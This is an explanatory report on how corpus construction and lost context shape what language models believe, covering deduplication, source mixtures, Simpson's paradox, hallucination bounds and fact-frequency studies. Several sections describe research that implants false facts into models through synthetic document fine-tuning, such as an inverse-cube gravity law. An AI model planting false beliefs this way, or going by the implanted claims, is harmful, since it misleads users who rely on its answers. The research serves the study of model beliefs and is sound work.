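# How Training Data and Its Context Shape What Language Models Believe

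## How a language model acquires facts and what it means for it to believe one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots run on these models, and people ask them factual questions, such as who won an election, how much of a drug is safe, or when a treaty came into force. The model learns most of the answers from the text its developers train it on. What it treats as fact therefore depends on which texts the developers chose, how often those texts make a claim, and how much they include about who made the claim, when, and whether that person meant it seriously.

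### From text to weights

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to make this quantity smaller:

loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t in the document, and the model predicts it using only the tokens before it. Each time the model trains on the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the adjustment makes "Paris" slightly more likely after "The capital of France is" and similar phrases.

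The formula has no term for truth. A document that put the capital in Lyon would change the weights by the same rule, and the main protection against the error is that few documents contain it. The formula accounts for context only when that context appears among the earlier tokens. The model can learn to expect different claims in a novel than in an atlas, but only if the text opens with signs that it is a novel.

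Language models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published all of its training data along with the models. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens followed, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice on tasks with checkable results.

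Fine-tuning is training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, and many experiments on belief use it too. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and forum posts that all assume a chosen claim is true, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

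A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Its in-context knowledge is what it reads in the prompt, such as a document the user pastes in. The two behave differently, as *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) showed with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Sutradhar and Roger placed a false fact in the prompt and counted the model as believing it only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the ordinary model met that standard 9 percent of the time. When it went along with the fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from.

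Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned the model on documents about ten thousand other false facts, each document preceded by its own fact. The rate on facts the model had never trained on rose to 86 percent. For many kinds of fact, the model also reasoned from the prompt on indirect questions nearly as often as a model trained on that fact. It still abandoned the fact more easily when a user pushed back. A fact in a prompt normally has a visible origin, and the model needed a good deal of training to stop mentioning that origin. Knowledge stored in a model's parameters has no label showing its origin unless the training text supplied one.

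### How developers make a corpus

The corpus is the collection of texts a model trains on. Most of it comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2007. Common Crawl's raw files contain each page's HTML, its address and the time of the crawl. The corpus for Olmo 3 started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 of these crawls, running to the end of 2024.

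The first step turns HTML into plain text, which removes most of a page's layout. Extraction programs drop menus, hidden elements and visual styling, and they generally keep a link's words but not its address. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three widely used programs. One generally deletes tables, another sometimes runs columns together, and the third can lose the contents of cells. The choice of program also affects which pages get into the corpus. After identical filtering, only 39 percent of the pages that survived did so under more than one program.

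Filtering comes next. The Olmo 3 team used web addresses to block spam and adult sites, then removed pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. The address has now done its work. A corpus file may keep it in a separate field as source metadata, but in ordinary training the model sees only the text. (Some researchers have tried putting the address back in front of each document.)

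The publication date is less likely to be kept. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with four well-known web pipelines, FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, and reports that none of them extracts metadata such as the publication date. The crawl date remains available for a while, but it records when a machine fetched the page, which may be years after somebody wrote it.

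Then the developers remove duplicates. For Olmo 3 this happened in three passes:

- Deleting exact copies cut the collection from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents.
- Deleting near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, brought it to 9.8 billion. The team kept whichever copy had the latest crawl date.
- Deleting long passages that recur across documents removed another 14 percent of the text. Typical targets are headers and footers.

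The second pass can discard the original publisher's copy and keep a reprint. The third may remove any notice that a site repeats word for word on every page. A satire site's disclaimer could well be such a notice, though nobody involved reports having checked.

The last step is mixing. A classifier scored every Olmo 3 web page for quality, using chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum devoted to plain explanations as its examples of good text. The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles helpful prose, not whether it is accurate. Of the four established pipelines in Gan and colleagues' comparison, two partly take factual accuracy into account and two do not. After scoring, the Olmo 3 team dropped the lowest-scoring pages, repeated the best ones up to seven times, and combined the web text with other sources. Web pages made up 76 percent of the final tokens, academic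 PDFs about 14 percent, and Wikipedia with its sister site Wikibooks 0.04 percent. Processing removed web references from the PDFs and markup, including links and footnotes, from the Wikipedia articles.

You therefore can't tell how often a claim appeared in a model's training data by counting its appearances on the open web. Removing duplicates may reduce a press release on a thousand sites to a single copy, while one well-written explainer may be included seven times. Olmo 3's pipeline is not unusual. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a 20.7-trillion-token corpus, with web pages crawled up to October 2025. Its web pipeline has the same main steps: extracting the main text, blocking pages by web address, removing duplicates and filtering with a quality model.

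### What "belief" means for a model

When researchers say that a model believes a claim, they mostly mean that it has a stable tendency to answer and reason as if the claim were true. This usage implies nothing about consciousness. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, count a model as believing a fact if its behaviour fits that fact across many different situations, but they add that it remains uncertain whether models really have beliefs.

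This report uses "belief" instead of "knowledge" partly because much of the interesting material is false. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives another reason, which is that a model knowing something is different from people coming to know it by using the model. The second can happen without the first, much as a reader can learn from an encyclopedia that knows nothing. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) also uses "belief" instead of "knowledge", for similar reasons. It tests whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, and whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it.

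Whether the word earns its keep is partly an empirical matter. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of the responses they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For yes-or-no decisions the rule was

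logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)),

with α and β fitted separately for each prompt. If a model's responses had no common core, one number could not predict them. For the most capable models the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models did much worse, and adding a second hidden number brought no detectable gain. Probabilities that the models stated outright turned out to be fairly good measures of z.

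That is decent support for the vocabulary, but it bears less directly on stored facts because the cases concerned uncertain outcomes described in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons, so a "stable tendency" can still vary somewhat.

### How researchers measure it

Suppose a model has trained on documents claiming that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). The cheapest check compares the probabilities of competing answers:

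log p("450" | question) − log p("350" | question)

A positive result favours the false claim. Sutradhar and Roger use this kind of check to test whether a model can still tell real things from made-up ones. They prompt it with "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional", averaging over several wordings because a single one can mislead. Multiple-choice questions work similarly.

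Open questions let the model answer in its own words, and a second language model then judges which version the answer fits. Indirect questions never mention the claim. For example, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ask the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also challenge the model by telling it that it has been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, by asking it to find the errors in a passage that repeats the claim, or by having another model argue against it over four turns.

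Probes skip the answers and look inside. While a model processes a sentence it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues recorded these for 200 pairs of correct and incorrect English–Spanish translations, averaged each group, and subtracted:

d = mean(activations, true) − mean(activations, false)

How far a new sentence's activations lie along d indicates whether the model represents the sentence as true. The probe was about 95 percent accurate on simple statements about cities and the sizes of numbers, so it had picked up more than translation. However, Slocum and colleagues point out that a model may still believe implanted claims that a probe can separate from ordinary true ones. Their synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than normal web text, and a probe might be responding to that.

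Slocum and colleagues combine these tests in the notion of belief depth, which has three criteria:

1. Generality: the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning, including those only indirectly connected with it.
2. Robustness: the claim survives the model's own scrutiny and direct challenge.
3. Internal representation: inside the model, the claim looks like statements the model treats as true.

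The list does not include whether the model repeats the claim when asked. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reuses many of these tests and scores direct questioning as a separate dimension. How deeply a model believes an implanted claim depends heavily on the method used to implant it and on how plausible the claim already was.

One test is not enough to tell whether a model believes a claim, because the model may use the claim in one task and reject it in another. The gravitational force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the force. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on documents stating that the force falls with the cube, which would leave an eighth. The model used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but picked the square law when shown descriptions of both and asked which was more likely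 to be true. Slocum and colleagues found the same inconsistency in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, which used the false law in its calculations and then correctly marked it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

A study would report a successful implant if it used only physics problems, and a failure if it used only the side-by-side comparison. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes a similar point about a model's internal states. It gives four criteria for calling a state belief-like, any one of which can mislead on its own: accuracy, coherence between related claims, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output.

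### Four kinds of context

The context of a claim is the information a reader needs to interpret it. It comes in four kinds, which usually appear in different places on a web page.

| Kind of context | What it tells the reader | Where a web page usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who made the claim | Address, masthead, byline |
| Time and place | When and where it applies | Publication date, dateline |
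| Conditions | The circumstances in which it holds | Nearby sentences, table headings, footnotes |
| Standing | Whether it is asserted, fictional, disputed or withdrawn | Section labels, disclaimers, later notices on other pages |

"Water boils at 100°C" needs a condition, because water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and "The prime minister is visiting Berlin" needs a date and a country. Conditions have the best chance of surviving corpus building, because writers tend to include them in the text. A claim's standing, such as whether it has been retracted, is probably the most fragile. A journal may announce a retraction in a separate document, and nothing in the training formula links that notice to the article.

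A model may not use a document's context even when that context is in the prompt. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents about invented government agencies and similar subjects, each labelled with its source. An encyclopedia entry might put an agency's budget at $11 billion and a piece of fan fiction at $9.5 billion. When given both kinds of document, models did fairly well at preferring the reliable one. But when the only relevant document was fiction or an unattributed rant, every model tested repeated its figures more than 35 percent of the time, despite instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources, and most did so nearly always. The models dated from early 2025, and those that reasoned before answering did better. When asked, all of them could correctly say which sources deserved more trust. Google's AI search summaries had failed similarly in 2024, when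 they advised people to put glue on pizza, apparently because of a joke on Reddit.

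## The argument that facts without their context mislead

A model can train on mostly honest, mostly accurate text and still come to believe something false, if the text has lost the information a careful reader would use to weigh it. The argument for this draws on statistics, theoretical work on why models invent facts, and research on how models represent a text's author, but nobody seems to have set it all out in one place.

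### Without sources, a model learns how much text makes a claim

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. Suppose that a fraction f of the training passages that answer it give A. If the model puts probability q on A, its average loss on those passages is

loss = − f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = f. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for A equals A's share of the text. (Real models have limited size and training, so they only get somewhere near this.)

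That share is itself an average over sources. Write P(s) for the fraction of the relevant text that comes from source s, and P(claim | s) for how often that source makes the claim. A model that cannot tell the sources apart learns the mixture

P(claim) = Σₛ P(s) · P(claim | s)

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes training data in nearly these terms. People with different beliefs and aims each write something, the corpus is a sample of what they wrote, and a language model is a smoothed version of the resulting distribution. The weight P(s) depends on how much a source writes and how much of it the developers keep, not on how good the source's evidence is or how often the things it describes happen in the world. The mismatch between how often things are described and how often they happen is known as reporting bias.

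In an invented example, ten documents answer a question. Eight are copies of one news agency report, which gives the answer A. The other two come from reporters who worked independently of the agency and of each other, and both give B. Each of the three sources is right 90 percent of the time. The model learns a probability of 0.8 for A because that is A's share of the text.

A reader who knows where the documents came from has three pieces of evidence, not ten. The probability of seeing these three reports is

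- if A is true: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009
- if B is true: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

If A and B were equally likely to begin with, B now has a probability of 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009) = 0.9. The reader gives A a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.8. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, it will answer A.

Assuming only two possible answers favors A. If there were ten, and mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong ones, two independent reporters would rarely make the same mistake, and B's probability would rise to about 0.99.

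Telling the model how reliable each document is would not fix this. Someone who knew the 90 percent figure, but not that eight of the ten documents have a single origin, could treat all ten as independent and put the odds at 9⁶, or 531,441 to 1, in favour of A.

Removing duplicates helps. If the filters caught all eight copies and kept one, A's share would fall to a third and B's would rise to 0.67. That is still short of 0.9, because the model is still counting documents rather than weighing evidence. Filters that look for matching text will also miss rewritten copies. And repeating the best-scoring pages, as in Olmo 3's corpus, can undo the gain. With seven copies of the agency report and one of each of the others, A's share would go back up to 7/9, or 0.78.

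### True sentences that have lost a condition

The news agency example involved a mistake, but a missing condition can mislead even when every sentence is true. In the standard illustration, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) compared treatments for kidney stones in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*. They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture, succeeded in 289 of 350. The puncture method looks better until you separate the patients by the size of their stones.

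| | Open surgery | Puncture method |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

*Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) uses a comparison of two kidney stone treatments to explain how a trend that holds in every group can reverse when the groups are combined. Open surgery succeeded more often than the puncture method on both small and large stones, but less often overall, at about 78 percent against 83 percent. Large stones are harder to treat, and doctors used open surgery for most of them. Three quarters of the open surgery patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of the others. If each treatment had been used on the same mix of stones as in all 700 patients, the rates would have been reversed, with open surgery succeeding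 about 83 percent of the time and the puncture method about 78 percent.

The pooled success rate has the same form as the mixture over sources, with stone size c in place of the source:

P(success | treatment) = Σ_c P(c | treatment) · P(success | treatment, c)

The paper's abstract gives the pooled figures. A model trained on the abstract alone would learn that the puncture method succeeded more often, which is true of those 700 patients. But if a user asked which treatment to choose, the model's answer would be wrong for patients with small stones and for patients with large ones, judging by the success rates for each group.

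Splitting the data is not always right, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* points to a test called the back-door criterion, which helps to decide whether to act on the pooled figures or the split ones. Stone size is a good variable to split by because it precedes the treatment and affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If you split the patients by something that the treatment itself changes, such as bleeding after the operation, the split figures could mislead and the pooled ones could be right. So a model needs the condition, and it also needs to know what role the condition plays. (Doctors chose the treatments here, so some other difference between the patients could still account for part of the result.)

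Most missing conditions are more ordinary than this, such as a date or a place. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) treats a claim as a pair ⟨scope, value⟩. The scope is the entity, time and place that the claim is about, and the claim is true if the value is right for that scope. For example, one claim might give California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and another the wage a year later. Both can be true if each keeps its date. Without the dates, they become conflicting answers to the same question, and the model learns whichever answer more text supports. *MAPLE* (2026) gives the example "Who is the president?", where a publication date would distinguish the competing answers.

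Wang, Chu and colleagues tested what happens when such claims appear in the prompt. They used 959 multiple-choice questions and six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and looked at the questions each model could answer correctly unaided. When they added a true statement about a different year, place or namesake, the models switched to the wrong answer the statement suggested in 29.3 percent of cases. With a false statement about the right year, place or entity, they switched in 75.4 percent of cases. When the prompt also contained the correct statement, the rates fell to 0.9 and 21.0 percent.

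The misplaced statements gave their scope explicitly, so the models could have noticed the mismatch. In a separate check on 200 questions, they recognised only 62.4 percent of the statements as inapplicable. Even when a model recognised that a statement did not apply, it chose the wrong answer 20.3 percent of the time if it saw only that statement. The models were reading these statements, not training on them, and they are small by current standards. But the results suggest that keeping the date in the text is not enough, because a model can still fail to apply it.

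### True facts that somebody selected

Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug, three of which succeed, and issues an accurate press release about each success but none about the failures. Given the words "A trial of the drug found", a model that learned about the drug only from these releases would assign a probability close to 1 to a description of a success, although the real success rate is 0.3. A reader who knows that the company doesn't publish its failures would conclude only that at least three trials succeeded.

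The model here lacks the rule somebody used to decide what to publish, which rarely appears in the text. A fact-checker could read the whole corpus and find no false sentence to remove. Naming the source helps only if the model has also learned how that source selects its material. Ahdritz and Kleiman deliberately set this problem aside in their test, which requires models to favour trustworthy sources. They count an outlet as trustworthy if its factual claims are consistently accurate, even if its coverage is selective.

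There is little direct evidence on selection. The closest is in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, where Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false social media posts about arson arrests during bushfires, which inflated the number of people involved. The models asserted that people had been arrested for arson even when they did not retain the inflated number. Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. Misleading wording about arrests led models to assert that arrests had occurred even when the number in the training text stayed at 24. Correcting the figure in a slanted sentence may therefore not remove the slant. However, the wording was itself misleading, so this isn't a clean test of accurate sentences chosen with an aim.

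### A model can often work out the source

The mixture formula assumed that the model cannot tell the sources apart. Often it can, and this is the best reply to the argument. A tabloid story, a journal article and a forum post differ in vocabulary, layout and subject matter, so the opening sentences often reveal which one it is. The prediction with the lowest loss is then

P(claim | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) · P(claim | text, s)

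The probability that this particular document comes from the source now replaces the source's overall share, P(s). The difference can be large. Suppose 1 percent of news-like text is satire, and a certain phrase is 50 times as common in satire as in real news. One such phrase raises the probability of satire to about a third, and a second, independent and equally telling phrase raises it to 96 percent. After a few sentences, nearly all the probability is on one source, and the model can learn that a satirical site's claims belong in satire.

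Andreas built a small version of this, using an invented encyclopedia in which each article has one author. Some authors believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe both, even though the two sets contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network on them without labeling the authors. The network still learned to distinguish the types of author. A simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state partway through an article, with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, the network generated propositions from that type's set 89 percent of the time.

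Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes an earlier experiment in which a network was trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review's rating was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy.

A model can infer the source of a claim only if the source leaves signs in the text, those signs come before the claim, and the corpus contains enough similar text for the model to learn the pattern. Satire and fan fiction often meet these conditions, but most of the examples above do not. The eight copies of the agency report all read like competent journalism, and no copy contains any sign that the other seven exist. A model also can't infer the size of a kidney stone from a text's style. A press release is recognizable by its style, so the model might learn to expect good news from it, but it still wouldn't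 know how the seven other trials went.

Comparing documents would help, but training gives a model little opportunity to do that. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models often don't see several documents at once during training, let alone several on the same subject. To detect a contradiction, the model has to rely on what it has already learned, which isn't clearly attributed to sources either.

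Unreliable sources can also resemble reliable ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 real news articles from Reuters with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted conflicting details into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Although every article was labelled with its source, GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 28.8 percent of the time, compared with an average failure rate of 20.3 percent on machine-written documents, whose styles differed more. Llama 3.3 70B's failure rates were 43.1 and 32.3 percent. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the similar writing styles made the real articles harder to tell apart, although they did not test that explanation separately.

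A deeper problem is that recognising a source is different from knowing whether to trust it. Andreas's network could separate the authors almost perfectly, but nothing in its training indicated which set of propositions was true. In real corpora, agreement offers some evidence of truth, because independent, honest writers tend to agree when they are right and make different mistakes when they are wrong. Agreement stops being useful evidence when the false answers all follow one consistent rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that small models mostly gave such answers about as much probability as correct ones.

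People usually ask a model questions without any surrounding document, so the question's wording is the main clue to what kind of author should answer. Andreas argues that a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs has no belief of its own about what they disagree on, and that beliefs exist only for the author it is currently modelling. Post-training arguably changes this by making one careful, helpful author the default. But the agency report in the example also had a careful, helpful tone, and its answer was wrong.

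### Facts that appear only once

Models also state falsehoods for a reason unrelated to lost context. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn. Researchers call such plausible but false output hallucination, and some of it follows from statistics alone.

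The original proof is in Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the corpus, such as birthdays or what a stranger had for lunch. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. As a fraction of all the facts sampled, they give a good estimate of how often new text would contain a fact that the training data lacks. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.
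2. Assume the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. It must then give statements it has never seen about as much total probability as they have in real text.
3. The model has no way to tell the unseen truths from the unseen falsehoods.
4. Falsehoods vastly outnumber truths (a person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones), so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

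With n training documents, and M for the number of facts seen exactly once divided by n, the simplest version of the result holds for at least 99 percent of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples, that each contains at most one fact, and that all of those facts are true. It also assumes that the statements missing from the training data are all equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in new text. Without the last assumption, the penalty for the ratio of facts to falsehoods grows with the size of the corpus. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound then becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough.

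Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their bound is

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, sr is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, and δ measures miscalibration. The smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question is m, which is 364 for birthdays. If sr is 0.2 and N is a billion, the two middle terms add up to about 0.01, so a calibrated model will get at least 19 percent wrong. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate exceeds sr by at most 13/√N.

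This applies to base models, which tend to be well calibrated because pretraining rewards calibration. It does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Post-training can similarly reduce hallucination while making calibration worse. One obstacle is that developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

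The bound also doesn't cover facts that tend to appear several times in the training data, or facts that follow rules, as arithmetic does. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong. Most papers and books are mentioned in several places, so the bound doesn't explain why models invent references, but limited model capacity might.

Both proofs assume error-free training data, so the bound would hold even if every document came with its full context. Kalai and colleagues treat errors in the training data as a separate cause of model errors, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and give no theorem for it. In practice, the two causes produce different patterns of error. A model guessing a birthday tends to give a different date each time, while one that learned A from eight copies of a mistaken report will mostly answer A.

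Repetition also affects guesses and copied mistakes in opposite ways. A model has a better chance of learning a birthday if it appears in several documents instead of one, but copying a mistaken report into more documents reinforces the mistake. Removing duplicates can therefore help with copied mistakes while making guesses more likely, since some facts that used to appear several times will now appear only once. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that case, because copies of one document are not independent samples, but developers still face the trade-off.

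## Comparing how often corpora state a fact with what models answer

If a model learns from how much text supports each answer, it should do better on facts that more documents state. Researchers can test this when a model's developers have published its training corpus. They collect questions with known answers, count the documents that state each answer, and ask the model the questions. Then they compare its accuracy on rare and common facts.

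The hard part of this comparison is counting how often a corpus states a fact. Writers can say that Dante was born in Florence in hundreds of ways, and no search finds them all. Most studies instead count the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence, because a document that names both often states the connection.

### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted pairs of names in five corpora totaling 2.1 terabytes of text. They read a sample of 300 matching documents and found that a third contained enough information to answer the question, another 27 percent contained something relevant, and about 40 percent contained nothing relevant.

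Even with such a noisy count, accuracy clearly rose with the number of matching documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when its corpus had around ten matching documents, and more than 55 percent when it had around 10,000. Larger models did better, but their accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. This estimate extends a trend line over nearly seven orders of magnitude, so it's more an illustration than a forecast.

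Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to check whether questions about rare facts are just harder. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, but they had the relevant article in front of them, while the models answered without it.

Retraining gives better evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every document that matched a sample of the questions, which was about 30 percent of the corpus. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had had many matching documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. So training on the matching documents probably does cause models to learn the answers.

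Collecting more web text may not help much with rare facts. The five corpora came from separate projects, but ranking facts by their number of matching documents gave similar results in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### When a common pairing beats the right answer

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, also counted how often wrong answers appear in the training data. They used the Pile, an open 800-gigabyte corpus, and models trained on it, the largest of which was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Here are some of GPT-J's mistakes and the number of documents that mention each answer together with the subject of the question.

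| Question | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Where was *La Promesse* created? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

In 38 percent of its errors, GPT-J chose a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. The figure was 95 percent for facts whose right answer hardly ever appeared with the subject. Some of that increase would occur even with random guessing, because when the right answer is rare, more of the wrong answers appear with the subject more often than it does.

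As a simple baseline, Kang and Choi wrote a program that always picks the candidate answer that appears with the subject in the most documents. When it could choose only among answers of the right type, it got about 60 percent of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. The program only counts documents and doesn't represent relations such as birthplace or ownership. GPT-J may not work the same way, but the equal scores show that a model can do well on a test of factual knowledge by learning which words appear together.

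Larger models answered more questions correctly, but accuracy still correlated with the counts. Kang and Choi found the same correlation in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although they used the Pile as a stand-in for those models' unpublished training data.

### What newer studies have added

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) improved the counting in *NanoKnow*. They used nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining corpus of 97 million educational web pages is public. For each question, they retrieved 100 candidate documents, kept those containing the exact answer, and had a language model judge whether the surrounding passage answered the question. The last step is needed because a document can contain the answer's words without answering the question. For example, the answer to a question about who won a college basketball title was South Carolina, but one document mentioned South Carolina only because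 another team had lost to it.

With these cleaner counts, the two larger sizes of nanochat were more than twice as accurate on answers found in over 50 documents as on answers found in one to five. When Gu and colleagues found no document with the answer, the one model they tested was right about 1 percent of the time. The smallest models showed no effect of frequency, but they got only about 1 percent of questions right even when the answer was in the corpus. Putting a relevant passage in the prompt roughly doubled the accuracy of the larger models on one set of questions and reduced the effect of frequency without eliminating it.

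Other studies follow a model through training. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a function of how many times a fact has appeared in training so far, rather than looking for a single moment when the model learns it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested saved copies of OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's document count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it, and the correlation was already that strong after about 125 billion tokens.

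Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall from a single cut-off in document count. In English, the rule "the model recalls a fact if at least 108 documents mention it" was right 82 percent of the time, but the model recalled roughly 80 percent of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have done nearly as well. In the other languages, many of the rule's errors were facts that the model recalled despite a low count. Liu and colleagues attribute these mostly to learning from English text, especially where the answer is a name, so counting documents in one language can miss relevant evidence in another.

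Frequency also affects how a model represents facts internally. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether one linear formula could stand in for a whole relation, such as the one from countries to their largest cities:

o ≈ W s + b

Here, s is the model's internal representation of the subject, o is its representation of the answer, and W and b are the same for every pair in the relation. To test a formula, Merullo and colleagues used it to edit the representation of one subject and checked whether the model switched to another subject's answer. The success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers appeared together, compared with 0.66 for how often the subjects appeared at all. In OLMo-7B, the formulas worked reliably for relations whose pairs appeared together more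 than about 1,000 times on average, and the stage of training made little difference. They put the threshold at about 4,000 for a smaller OLMo model. This suggests that frequency affects how the model represents facts internally, as well as whether it answers correctly.

The most recent evidence covers much larger models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. For 16 open models, they fitted

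quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S + constant)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. By this formula, a tenfold increase in model size is worth as much as a more than thousandfold increase in the literature on a topic. Size alone explained 42 percent of the variation in quality and topic frequency another 18 percent.

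DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. At the other end of the range, Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book with different years. Smith and colleagues had no access to the models' corpora, so they took S from a catalogue of publications. It measures how much scholars have written on a topic, not how much of that writing was in any model's training data.

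### What people leave unsaid

All these studies count facts that people bother to write down. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) pointed out that writers leave out what everyone knows, which is the main source of reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) repeat the standard example that "people murder" appears more often in text than "people breathe". A program that used how often phrases appear to estimate how often events happen would rank murder as more common than breathing.

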